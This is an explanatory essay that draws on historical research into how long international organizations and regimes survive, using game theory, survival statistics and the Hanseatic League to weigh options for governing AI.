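# What the History of Competing Institutions Shows About Which AI Governance Regimes Last

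## What is a lasting regime, and what do "cooperative" and "competitive" mean here?

An international regime is the set of rules, practices and bodies by which states, and sometimes firms, govern a single issue such as trade, air traffic or nuclear weapons. Some regimes have lasted more than a century, while others collapsed within a few years, and people who design rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often use this difference to support their arguments. They have to judge which of three arrangements would still be in place in twenty years: one shared body for AI, several rival bodies, or no agreement at all, with rivalry keeping order because each side holds back for fear of what the other would do.

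In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a single body for very advanced AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded and many people expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found historical arguments for both. Comparing the two options requires a definition of "still standing".

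### Regimes, treaties, organizations and standards bodies

Most scholars start from Krasner's definition in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which says that a regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international relations. In trade, for instance, the belief that open markets make countries richer is a principle, the obligation to treat all trading partners alike is a norm, a ceiling on a particular tariff is a rule, and the way members agree on a new ceiling is a procedure.

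A single deal is not a regime. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, does not count the restraints of the Korean War as a regime. Those restraints, such as leaving enemy sanctuaries unbombed, rested on short-term calculation, and behaviour changed when power and interests did. By the same test, a balance of power is not a regime if states only line up against whoever is strongest, but it is if they also refrain from destroying an essential rival. So order can last a long time without a regime. The looser word "arrangement" covers both a treaty and a standoff.

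A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies their duty to carry it out in good faith, though no world government enforces that duty. A regime may include many treaties or none.

An international organization has at least three member states, a secretariat (a permanent staff) and regular meetings. Roger and Rowan (2020) point out that the usual counts include only bodies that states founded through a legally binding agreement, and so leave out informal organizations that share many of the same features. This omission affects any statistic about survival. A standards body writes technical specifications, such as the dimensions of a shipping container. Its members are often firms, engineers or national institutes rather than governments, and companies mostly follow its standards because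 their customers and suppliers do.

### Lasting, working and staying busy

Durability is how long an arrangement stays in force, whether or not it achieves anything. Effectiveness is how much behaviour differs from what it would have been without the arrangement. Effectiveness is much harder to observe, since governments may join an organization that requires only what they already planned to do. Activity is whether anyone meets and produces anything under the arrangement.

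The three do not always occur together. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) describes the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic bloc dating from 1988 that went dormant within four months of its founding. In 2012 its members met in full for the first time in eighteen years. A dataset that records only whether an organization exists would count the union as alive throughout. The Economic Community of West African States has been durable and active, but for decades it did little to free trade, its original purpose. It turned to security in 1990 and became effective at peacekeeping. An arrangement can also work and then end. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) mentions central banks that agree to steady a currency. They succeed or fail within a limited time, and nobody would call the agreement a failure for being short.

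Gray calls organizations "zombies" if they keep their offices open and carry on minimal activity but make little progress on their mandate. To count as alive, an organization must meet at least once a year and make some progress. Of the economic organizations in Gray's sample, about 52 percent were alive, nearly 38 percent were zombies and around 10 percent were essentially dead. A count of survivors that ignores activity will therefore include many zombies. Outright death is also common over the long run, and Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* counts more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations that states have created since 1815 as dead.

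Dating the end of a regime takes judgement too. Krasner treats new rules and procedures as changes within a regime, and new principles and norms as a change of the regime itself. But the parties may disagree about which has happened. When industrial countries granted special trade preferences to poorer ones, they presented this as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while speakers for the poorer countries saw a new principle, redistribution, replacing the old one. A regime can also weaken without ending. Governments that bug embassies or send out spies as diplomats weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but they do it secretly, which suggests that they still accept the norm. The Iranian government challenged the norm itself when groups acting with its approval seized American diplomats.

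### Two meanings of competition

In a cooperative arrangement, rivals accept common limits, rules or disclosure, though they need not be friends or equals. Keohane's *After Hegemony* describes one state's dominance as depending on an unequal kind of cooperation. In a competitive arrangement, order depends on rivalry. States may deter one another with threats, deny one another a technology, or promote rival sets of rules.

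"Competition" can mean competition between states or between institutions. States compete for power, markets or a technical lead. Institutions compete to do the same task, and for the members, money and authority that come with it. Either kind can occur without the other.

| | One body does the job | Rival bodies do the job |
|---|---|---|
| States compete hard in the field | Inmarsat: the United States and the Soviet Union share a maritime satellite system | Intelsat and Intersputnik: American-led and Soviet-led satellite organizations |
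| States compete little in the field | International Civil Aviation Organization: common rules for air traffic | International Energy Agency and International Renewable Energy Agency: overlapping work on renewables |

The top row compares two cases with the same rivals and broadly the same technology. The United States led the creation of Intelsat, a cooperative for communications satellites, in the 1960s. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, later told Congress that it was meant partly as a counterweight to Soviet dominance in space technology. The Soviet Union declined to join and later sponsored Intersputnik. A CIA analysis listed Intelsat's voting rule as the first Soviet objection. Votes depended on each country's investment and use, so in 1964 the Soviet Union would have had 0.5 percent of them, compared with 61 percent for the United States. Soviet officials also saw the goal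 of a "single" global system as hostile to their own satellites. Yet both countries joined Inmarsat, which began in 1979 to serve ships at sea, and by the mid-1980s they held the two largest stakes, 23 percent for the United States and 14 percent for the Soviet Union. Inmarsat's better terms for the Soviet Union can't be the whole explanation, since the two organizations also had different purposes and began fifteen years apart. But the contrast does show that hostile states don't have to end up in separate bodies.

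Friendly states don't always share an institution either. In 2009 several members of the International Energy Agency led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency, although the older agency had worked on renewables for decades. In *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, Van de Graaf (2013) attributes the decision to domestic preferences and to particular interests having captured the existing agency.

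Institutional overlap occurs when two bodies do similar work on one issue, often for the same members. A regime complex is a set of overlapping bodies and rules with no single authority above them, a term Raustiala and Victor introduced in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, regard the missing authority as the essential feature. Within a country, a court or legislature can usually decide which of two conflicting rules prevails, but nobody can do so definitively between international bodies, so a government that loses in one may try to undo the decision in another.

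Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the result one wants. Governments have done it, for example, by choosing the election monitors they expected to be most lenient. Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish this from regime shifting, in which a government moves between bodies to change the wider rules. Governments have often done both with intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues recount that richer countries resisted efforts to handle the subject in the UN's trade and development conference, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later moved it to the World Trade Organization. Developing countries lost ground there and turned to the World Health Organization, among others, for statements that took public health into account, which they then used to negotiate exceptions at the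 World Trade Organization. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, add the more drastic option of creating a competing institution.

### Coordination and collaboration problems

How long an arrangement can last depends heavily on what its members would gain by leaving or cheating. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from following the same rule, and nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. Suppose two states each choose between radio standards X and Y. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

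| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both states use X, a state that switches alone sees its payoff fall from 3 to 0. The agreement is self-enforcing and needs no inspectors, because even a state that switched secretly would be worse off. But a stable agreement isn't necessarily the best one available. If using Y together would give each state 4, both would still stay with X unless they could arrange to switch together.

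In a collaboration problem, by contrast, everyone gains from joint restraint, but each gains more by cheating unnoticed. For example, two states could each limit a weapon. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3 (R). If neither does, each gets 1 (P). If only one does, it gets 0 (S) and the cheater gets 5 (T). Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
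|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A does not restrain | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better without restraint whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so in a single round both end up with 1 although they could have had 3. Fearon reports that the political scientist Arthur Stein used this division to classify real regimes, putting radio and air traffic conventions under coordination and the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks under collaboration.

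### When restraint can hold

Repetition changes the result because a state that cheats today can lose the other's restraint tomorrow. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to this one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff in the next round counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. The weight is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose also that retaliation is permanent, so that once one side sees the other cheat, neither ever restrains itself again.

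A state that keeps to the agreement gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two states that give next year at least half as much weight as this year can sustain mutual restraint with no authority above them.

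If cheating goes unnoticed for two periods, the cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.71. For a state with d = 0.6, restraint is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5. If the other side notices cheating after one period, cheating is worth 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, and the agreement holds. If the other side needs two periods, cheating is worth 5 + 3 + 0.9 = 8.9, and the agreement fails, even though the treaty text, the governments and the stakes are the same.

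| Periods before the other side notices | Smallest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

This is the basic case for verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Fearon derives the same logic in a continuous-time model. The model multiplies the rate at which states discount the future by the delay in detecting violations, so halving the delay offsets a doubling of the discount rate. Fearon also gives the example of satellites that could monitor weapons, which made some arms treaties feasible for the first time.

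Equally powerful states find unequal deals harder to sustain than equal ones. If the total gain from mutual restraint stays the same but one state gets 4 and the other gets 2, the favoured state needs a d of only 0.25, but the deal fails unless the other state's d is at least 0.75. A shift in power can also break an agreement. If one state comes to expect 2 instead of 1 from an open race, its threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and an agreement that held at 0.6 no longer does. Susan Strange, whose sceptical essay appeared in the same 1982 collection as Krasner's definition, thought that regimes in general are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived national interest changes. The model partly supports her view, since a change in payoffs can destroy an agreement, but one with fast detection and patient members can survive a larger change.

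Most real cases involve both coordination and collaboration. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts with bargaining over which deal to adopt, which resembles a coordination problem with conflicting preferences, and that most attempts then face the problem of enforcing the deal. States that care a great deal about the future find an agreement easier to keep, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they expect to live with those terms for a long time. In Fearon's model, when either deal would be enforceable and the states don't settle at once, the expected wait for an agreement grows without limit as they come to value the future as highly as the present.

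## How often do international organizations end, and what do the survivors have in common?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* covers 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended, after an average of 23 years. About 22 percent of the deaths came within ten years of the founding, and 51 percent came within twenty. Many scholars had shared the assumption in the title of Susan Strange's 1998 essay, *Why do international organisations never die?* Because founding an organization takes long and costly negotiation, they expected governments to reform an old body rather than start again.

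### Five ways of ending

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sorted the deaths by what happened to the organization.

| Way of ending | Number | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | 61 | A new organization with a different membership, mandate or function takes over | The Eurasian Economic Union replaced the Eurasian Economic Community in 2015 |
| Dissolution | 58 | The members agree to close it | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
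| Desuetude | 48 | It shows no activity for more than ten years | Conference of Independent African States |
| Merger or absorption | 40 | It joins another organization | Two space bodies formed the European Space Agency in 1975 |
| Expiry | 4 | Its founding treaty runs out | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |
| Unknown | 6 | | |

(The published counts add up to 217, one short of the total.)

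The 39 percent figure counts successions and mergers as deaths, although governments usually go on cooperating on the same subject under another name after either one. Excluding the 61 successions and 40 mergers leaves 117 deaths, or about 21 percent of the 561 organizations.

Other researchers who separate these categories get similar results. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) followed 150 organizations up to 2014. By then 61 (41 percent) had ended in some way, but only 36 (24 percent) had ended without being replaced or absorbed by another body. For the wider population of 534 organizations, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) puts the share of outright deaths at 26 percent. The lower figures are the better guide to whether cooperation on a subject will stop, and the higher ones to whether a particular set of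 rules, members and voting rights will still be in force.

### Why 23 years is not a life expectancy

The average age at death excludes organizations that still exist, including the oldest. It also includes recently founded organizations only if they ended young. One founded in 1990, for example, could enter the 2015 average only if it ended before it was 25. Because states founded many organizations after 1945, the average is bound to be low.

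Statisticians call a case "censored" if observation stops before the event has happened. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using censored cases without assuming whether or when they will end. Suppose that three of five organizations ended, at ages 10, 20 and 39, and the other two are still active at ages 25 and 100. The three that ended lasted an average of 23 years, as in the real data. A survival analysis instead takes each age at which an organization ended, calculates the share of organizations under observation at that age that survived past it, and multiplies these shares together.

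| Age | Under observation | What happens | Estimated share surviving beyond this age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | One ends | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | One ends | 60% |
| 25 | 3 | One drops out of the calculation, still active | 60% |
| 39 | 2 | One ends | 30% |

The estimated share of organizations surviving falls below one half at age 39, so the median survival time is 39 years, although those that ended did so at an average age of only 23. An organization that is now 25 enters the estimate only as having lasted at least 25 years.

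Using this method, Debre and Dijkstra estimate a median survival time of about 65 years, nearly three times the average age at which organizations ended. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 11 of the 24 organizations that began before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

Both studies find that international organizations are most likely to end early on. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that survival chances fall quickly over the first thirty years and level off at about fifty years, while Debre and Dijkstra find that the risk levels off at around forty. Older organizations may be safer because their members have built their own routines around them, or because the fragile ones have already ended.

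### Which kinds of organization last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared types of organization using a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is roughly the chance that an organization that has reached a given age will end in the following year. The model estimates how much a feature, such as having only European members, multiplies this chance when the other features are held constant, and it assumes the multiplier is the same at every age. The coefficient for European organizations is 1.975, so at any given age a European organization was about seven times as likely to end as a global one (e^1.975 ≈ 7.2).

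Eilstrup-Sangiovanni ran the model twice, once counting every kind of ending as a death and once counting successions and mergers as survivals. The table converts some of the coefficients into factors. An asterisk marks a result too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

| Comparison | All endings count | Only dissolution, expiry and desuetude count |
|---|---|---|
| European vs global | 7.2 | 2.3* |
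| African vs global | 6.4 | 1.4* |
| American vs global | 5.9 | 2.2* |
| Security vs economic | 1.3* | 1.8 |
| Technical or scientific vs economic | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The definition of death matters a great deal for regional bodies. Under the broad definition they look far more fragile than global ones. Under the narrow definition the gap shrinks and could be due to chance, which suggests that many regional bodies gave way to another organization rather than to nothing. (Without any adjustment for other features, 41 percent of regional and 28 percent of global organizations had ended by 2015.)

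The extra risk for security organizations only becomes clear under the narrow definition. States tend not to replace an alliance or a disarmament body when it ends. Technical and scientific bodies have a low risk under either definition, and those that do end tend to be succeeded by or merged with another organization. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2020), a later analysis by the same author, finds that security organizations had more than twice the risk of technical ones over the whole period. Technical bodies handle matters of low political importance with clear practical benefits, and many of their tasks resemble coordination problems.

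International organizations also end in waves. A quarter of existing organizations ended in the 1930s and 29 percent in the 1940s. The rate was 5 percent in the 1980s, then rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that outside shocks such as wars are a leading immediate cause, and that organizations are most likely to end if they are new, have few members or lack a strong central structure.

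The First World War allows a cleaner comparison, because every organization of the time faced the same shock. On its eve there were 47. By 1929, according to *Death of international organizations*, 16 had ended:

- 2 of the 19 technical bodies, 6 of the 10 economic ones and both security organizations
- 4 of the 25 global bodies and 9 of the 12 European ones

The organizations that survived had 14 members on average, and those that ended had 7. Age made no difference, since the survivors averaged 23 years and the others 22. The sample is small, but the results fit those for the full two centuries. Fourteen of the 31 survivors still existed a century later, including the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union.

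Some organizations survived the war only on paper. A conference that standardized railway equipment across Europe was practically deadlocked from 1914 and dissolved in 1938. A technical subject gives an organization less protection once it has military value. Armies moved by rail, and France and Germany fought for control of the conference.

### Many members, or a large staff?

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each additional member state is associated with a hazard of ending about 3 percent lower. She advises caution about this finding because membership was measured at the end of an organization's life or, for survivors, in about 2015. A large membership could be a result of an organization's success as much as a cause, since states join successful organizations and leave failing ones.

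Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that open membership and a broad remit help organizations survive, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the First World War, 17 percent of open organizations ended, compared with 52 percent of restricted ones. But in the full model, which accounts for region and size, restricted organizations have a lower estimated risk of ending. Because 94 of the 110 global organizations are open, the model can barely separate the effect of being open from that of being global. The results for remit are also mixed. General-purpose organizations have a somewhat lower risk than economic ones, but on a separate measure, organizations that cover more issues have a slightly higher risk.

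Debre and Dijkstra found that international organizations with large secretariats, meaning more than 50 permanent staff, were much less likely to end. Depending on the model, their hazard of ending was between a tenth and a quarter of that for organizations with small secretariats. Debre and Dijkstra also checked the founding treaties for withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures, loosely worded mandates and majority voting, because many scholars had argued that flexible treaties last longer by letting members adjust them after a shock. These provisions made no measurable difference.

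The abstract slightly overstates the case in describing staff size as the only significant variable in explaining death. Majority voting and breadth of purpose are also significant in some models, and their effects change as an organization ages. Organizations that decide by majority die more often than others in their first years and less often after about ten. However, staff size has no clear effect on whether a successor replaces an organization. Members replace an organization more often when their preferences diverge and when it has few powers of its own, such as a procedure for settling disputes.

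Only four organizations in the sample with large secretariats ended. The Rhineland Commission ended after German rearmament, the League of Nations after the Second World War, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, after the end of the Cold War. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a body for cooperation on computing. It closed when its field was changing quickly and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organization, was competing with it.

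Two of Debre and Dijkstra's choices could make a large staff look more protective than it is. First, exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended. Where the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, they classed the organization as small, so an obscure one that had ended would tend to be counted as small whatever its true size. Second, they added six prominent organizations to their random sample, including the United Nations and NATO, and all six still existed in 2014. Still, the difference is large. In the wider population, Dijkstra and Debre call an organization "major" if at least half of all states have belonged to it, if it has strong powers such as a court, or if it has 50 or more staff. By the dataset's coding, 10 percent of the major organizations had ended, compared with 33 percent of the rest. None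 of the 11 that met all three conditions had ended.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Debre and Dijkstra agree that young organizations are more likely to end, but they disagree about whether the number of members matters. It has no significant effect in the sample of 150 organizations. Controlling for staff doesn't explain this result, because the effect is also missing from the models that leave staff out. The number of members is also often a poor guide to the number of staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, has 42 member states and 13 staff, while a Latin American plant and animal health body founded by eight states has 300 staff.

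A more likely reason is that 36 deaths are too few to reveal a moderate effect. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) analysed 485 organizations and used each one's membership from the year before, which partly corrects for organizations losing members as they die. It also found that organizations with more members survive better.

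Major wars probably end many international organizations, but few seem to end because of ordinary disputes between members. This would explain why the studies seem to disagree about war. Debre and Dijkstra find no effect from armed disputes between members, but most of their models begin in 1945 because they rely on UN votes to measure members' preferences, so those models cover neither world war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas start in 1909 and estimate that the hazard of an organization ending was about nine times higher during the First World War. It is less clear why organizations with large staffs tend to survive. Officials may defend their organization, or governments may give large staffs to the bodies they already mean to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra don't claim to settle which.

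### Zombies and afterlives

An organization needs only members, a secretariat and one full meeting every ten years to count as surviving in these datasets. Zombie organizations, which still operate but achieve little, easily meet that standard. Gray found that only about half of economic organizations function, so the survivors in the statistics include many zombies.

Even the basic facts can be hard to establish. Dijkstra and Debre date the last full meeting of the Arab Maghreb Union to 2007, while Gray dates it to 2012. Dijkstra and Debre also count the organization as defunct, although its secretariat still operates.

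Gray also looked at what separates living organizations from zombies, and found that trade organizations are more active where the secretariat has capable staff and can carry out policy on its own authority. This offers some reassurance about the staff result, since it suggests that capable officials do more than keep an organization in existence. But Gray's finding concerns the quality of staff and their freedom to act, which a count of employees doesn't measure.

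Some organizations leave a good deal behind when they end. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traced what became of 26 major organizations after they ended. It gave each up to three points for legal and institutional continuity (another body took over its functions, copied its structure or referred to it in legal documents) and up to three for its assets (property, personnel or a full transfer of everything). There was some continuity in 21 cases, with nine organizations fully replaced or absorbed and twelve carried on in part. The other five left nothing.

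The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which stopped work around 1939, is an example of partial continuity. In 1943 the wartime Allies began to set up the Food and Agriculture Organization in the United States, and its constitution did not mention the institute, which Fascist Italy had sponsored. The new organization still took on much the same functions and received the institute's library and archives. It moved to Rome in 1951, though two-thirds of its staff refused to go.

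The five organizations that left nothing behind often ended because a dominant state weakened. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon ended when Soviet power collapsed, and no other government wanted to continue their work.

The 21 out of 26 figure probably overstates continuity for organizations in general. Dijkstra and colleagues chose major bodies partly because these were the most likely to have an afterlife, and they counted even a modest inheritance as one. They also show that two leading datasets disagree on the afterlives of a fifth of the organizations that ended. For example, one codes the League of Nations as replaced and the other codes it as dead. The UN Charter never mentions the League, but the United Nations took over the League's Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials.

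### What happens when members leave

On 14 November 1936, Germany withdrew from the conventions behind several European river commissions. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts, the Elbe and Oder commissions never met again. The Rhine commission still operates and is the oldest existing international organization.

Such mixed results are typical. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas combined records of withdrawals with data on 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014. Only about 13 percent of withdrawals were from organizations that eventually died, and only 7 percent of deaths followed a withdrawal. In their statistical model, neither a member's notice of withdrawal nor the departure of several members at once significantly raises the risk of death in the following year.

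The estimated effect of withdrawals on an organization's risk of death is not statistically significant, but it is imprecise because both events are rare. The usual margin of error runs from a risk about 60 percent lower to one about six times higher. The results support saying that most organizations outlive a withdrawal, but they don't establish that withdrawals are harmless.

Which member leaves seems to matter. An organization's estimated risk of ending is about five times higher when a founding member gives notice. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost one founder in 1965 and three more in 1974, and ended in 1985. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think that quarrels over relations with France and over the organization's purpose led to both the exits and the organization's end, which would make the departures a symptom of those quarrels.

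When economically powerful members leave, the model gives the opposite result, a hazard of practically zero. An estimate that extreme usually means that no organization in the data died in the year after such a member gave notice. It is weak evidence that losing a rich member helps an organization, even though von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods. The plain counts are more informative. Economically powerful members left 51 organizations, five of which eventually died. The country later came back in about half of these withdrawals.

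The United States announced its exit from UNESCO in 1983 and returned twenty years later, saying that the organization had reformed. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organization lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and these reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. The International Bauxite Association, however, dissolved within a few years of Australia's departure. Australia mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and a producers' group could do little without it.

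Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. They report that none ended and that the United States rejoined six. However, their case list includes the International Tin Council, which ended in 1990, eight years after the United States left by not signing a new agreement.

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) uses a much broader definition and finds 115 US withdrawals between 1945 and 2020, including funding cuts and abandoned treaties. Institutions coped better if other powerful states took part or if they had substantial authority of their own, and worse if the United States had something their task required. For example, the Iranian government stopped complying with the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States left it.

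### The US withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the World Health Organization, and in July it did the same with UNESCO. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered withdrawal from another 66 organizations, 31 of them UN entities. These moves follow a decade of challenges to international organizations, which *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues, 2025) links to populism, the Trump presidency and more assertive emerging powers.

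Judging by the historical record, most of the organizations should survive, and the United States may well rejoin some of them. But the record doesn't fit this case well. The United States is economically powerful and a founding member of the World Health Organization and UNESCO, and those two characteristics have opposite effects in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's models. The data also contain no withdrawals on this scale. Twelve exits in 92 years gave the remaining members time to make up for each loss, whereas governments that want to replace American money and leadership now have to do so in dozens of organizations at once. Heinkelmann-Wild's results suggest that organizations with other strong and willing members, or with real authority of their own, will manage best.

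It is also too early for the death statistics to show much, because an organization that quietly stopped meeting in 2026 would not count as dead until 2036. The kind of sharp drop in activity that Gray measures would show up sooner.

### What falls outside the data

All of these counts exclude bilateral bodies and those whose main members are companies or other non-state groups. They would therefore exclude a safety body made up of AI companies and an AI agreement between the United States and China, just as they exclude the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The finding that flexible treaties don't help organizations survive also shouldn't be applied to a two-country deal. Debre and Dijkstra point out that most research in favour of flexibility concerns treaties, often bilateral ones, and that organizations may work differently.

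The data also leave out informal groupings of states, although Debre and Dijkstra cite work by Vabulas and Snidal that found them "remarkably durable". Bodies created by existing organizations, called emanations, are left out too. A UN panel or office for AI would probably be one of these. *Death of international organizations* cites earlier research by Shanks and colleagues, who found that between 1981 and 1992 emanations died at a significantly higher rate than organizations that states had founded directly. The figures of 21 and 39 percent would cover an AI agency only if at least three governments founded it themselves, as they did the International Atomic Energy Agency.

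## Does competition between institutions leave the better ones in place?

Technical organizations, global ones and those with large staffs tend to outlast the rest, but that doesn't show they do their work better. People who infer quality from survival usually assume something like natural selection, in which institutions compete, the weak ones fail, and whatever lasts must be doing something right. Scholars have tested this idea on medieval Europe, where kingdoms displaced leagues of trading towns, and on modern international organizations. Selection explains a good deal in the medieval case but much less in the modern one.

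### The selection argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. People who face a similar problem set up different institutions to deal with it.
2. These institutions need the same members, money and recognition, and there isn't enough for all of them.
3. Those that attract too little either fail or copy a more successful rival.
4. Over time the successful kinds come to make up most of what is left.

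Theories differ over whether failure or copying matters more. Organizational ecology, which Michael Hannan and colleagues developed in the 1980s and 1990s, emphasizes failure almost exclusively. Researchers have applied it mostly to businesses such as banks, restaurants and day-care centres. Abbott, Green and Keohane explain in *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance* that the theory assumes most organizations have too much inertia to change on a large scale. A population therefore changes mainly when new kinds of organization enter and old kinds drop out. Abbott and colleagues think that organizations, and the governments behind them, can also respond to competition by changing strategy.

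The four steps imply only that surviving institutions are good at attracting whatever keeps an institution going, not that they benefit the public. Survivors will also be better at solving the original problem only if the people who supply members and money can judge performance, care about it more than about their own influence, and are free to take their support elsewhere. Conditions also have to stay much the same, since an institution that suited the last fifty years may not suit the next fifty. And competition can only select among institutions that someone has tried.

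Even when all of this holds, selection can be slow. Suppose that 50 effective and 50 ineffective organizations start together, and that in each decade 10 percent of the effective ones and 20 percent of the ineffective ones end. After fifty years, about 30 effective and 16 ineffective organizations remain, so more than a third of the survivors are still ineffective. If the ineffective ones end at a rate of 12 percent per decade, they make up 47 percent of the survivors, only slightly less than the 50 percent at the start.

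Established institutions also have some protection from competition, which helps mediocre ones outlast better proposals. Replacing them takes considerable resources, and *Death of international organizations* collects other reasons scholars have given for their survival: governments learn to work with the rules they have, and officials who have finished their original task look for another.

### Why territorial states displaced the Hanseatic League

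The best-known long-run case is the rise of the modern state. Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, argues that this rise was not inevitable, because several kinds of institution replaced feudalism and the state won out only later. *Institutional selection in international relations* (1994) explains how it did.

Long-distance trade grew quickly in Europe from about 1100, but feudal law and custom made business difficult. France had perhaps 300 coin minters and Germany 600. Northern France had about 300 local codes of customary law, and England had perhaps 25,000 local variations in weights and measures. Merchants wanted fewer and more reliable rules. By the early fourteenth century, three kinds of institution offered such rules, and all three could raise more resources than feudal lords could.

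| | Clear final authority inside | Fixed borders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial states, such as England and France | Yes | Yes | Became the standard form |
| City-states, such as Venice and Florence | Weak | Yes | Declined slowly until Napoleon absorbed them |
| City-leagues, such as the Hanseatic League | No | No | Lost towns to territorial rulers and failed to win recognition |

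The Hanseatic League was an association of 160 to 200 towns that monopolized most of northern Europe's trade. It had a parliament, but each town carried out the parliament's decisions as it saw fit. A French or English king gained from simplifying the economy, because a richer kingdom paid more tax. The number of mints in France fell from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. Nobody in the League had both the authority and the incentive to do the same. The parliament expected the Dutch towns to adopt Cologne's weights and measures, but those towns profited from manipulating their own and had little reason to comply. Attempts at a common coinage also failed. Merchants relied on personal ties instead, and a member who formed a partnership with an outsider could lose two fingers.

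The towns faced a collaboration problem, since a town that broke the rules kept the whole gain while all the members shared the loss. Saxon towns were slow to help in a war against Denmark. Even Lübeck and Hamburg, the leading members, were once briefly expelled for breaking with the other towns.

This weakness made the Hansa a poor treaty partner. In 1437 its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, yet the league insisted that they still receive the English concessions. In the sixteenth century English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to the league's privileges. The league refused, fearing that the crown would make separate deals with individual towns. When English officials complained of piracy, the league replied that it could not control its members. Spruyt concludes that rulers preferred to deal with other territorial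 rulers, who could speak for everyone inside a known border and hold them to an agreement.

Rulers also decided who counted as a legitimate party. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognize the Hansa but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as individual cities. Spruyt argues that they excluded the league because it had no borders and might recruit towns inside somebody else's kingdom, so it didn't fit into a system of territorial states. Weakness can't explain the exclusion, since the league was far more powerful than any one of its towns.

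Territorial states also spread because German princes imitated their administration and law, while the Hansa shrank as towns left it for a prince's protection or declared themselves independent. The Italian city-states lasted longer because they had borders and conducted regular diplomacy, which made them acceptable to other rulers. Their internal problems resembled the Hansa's. Venice governed its mainland towns almost as colonies, kept some of their industries from competing with its own, and never issued a common body of law. Most of the city-states standardized weights and measures only in the eighteenth century. By then their reformers were taking Frederick the Great's Prussia and Catherine the Great's Russia as models.

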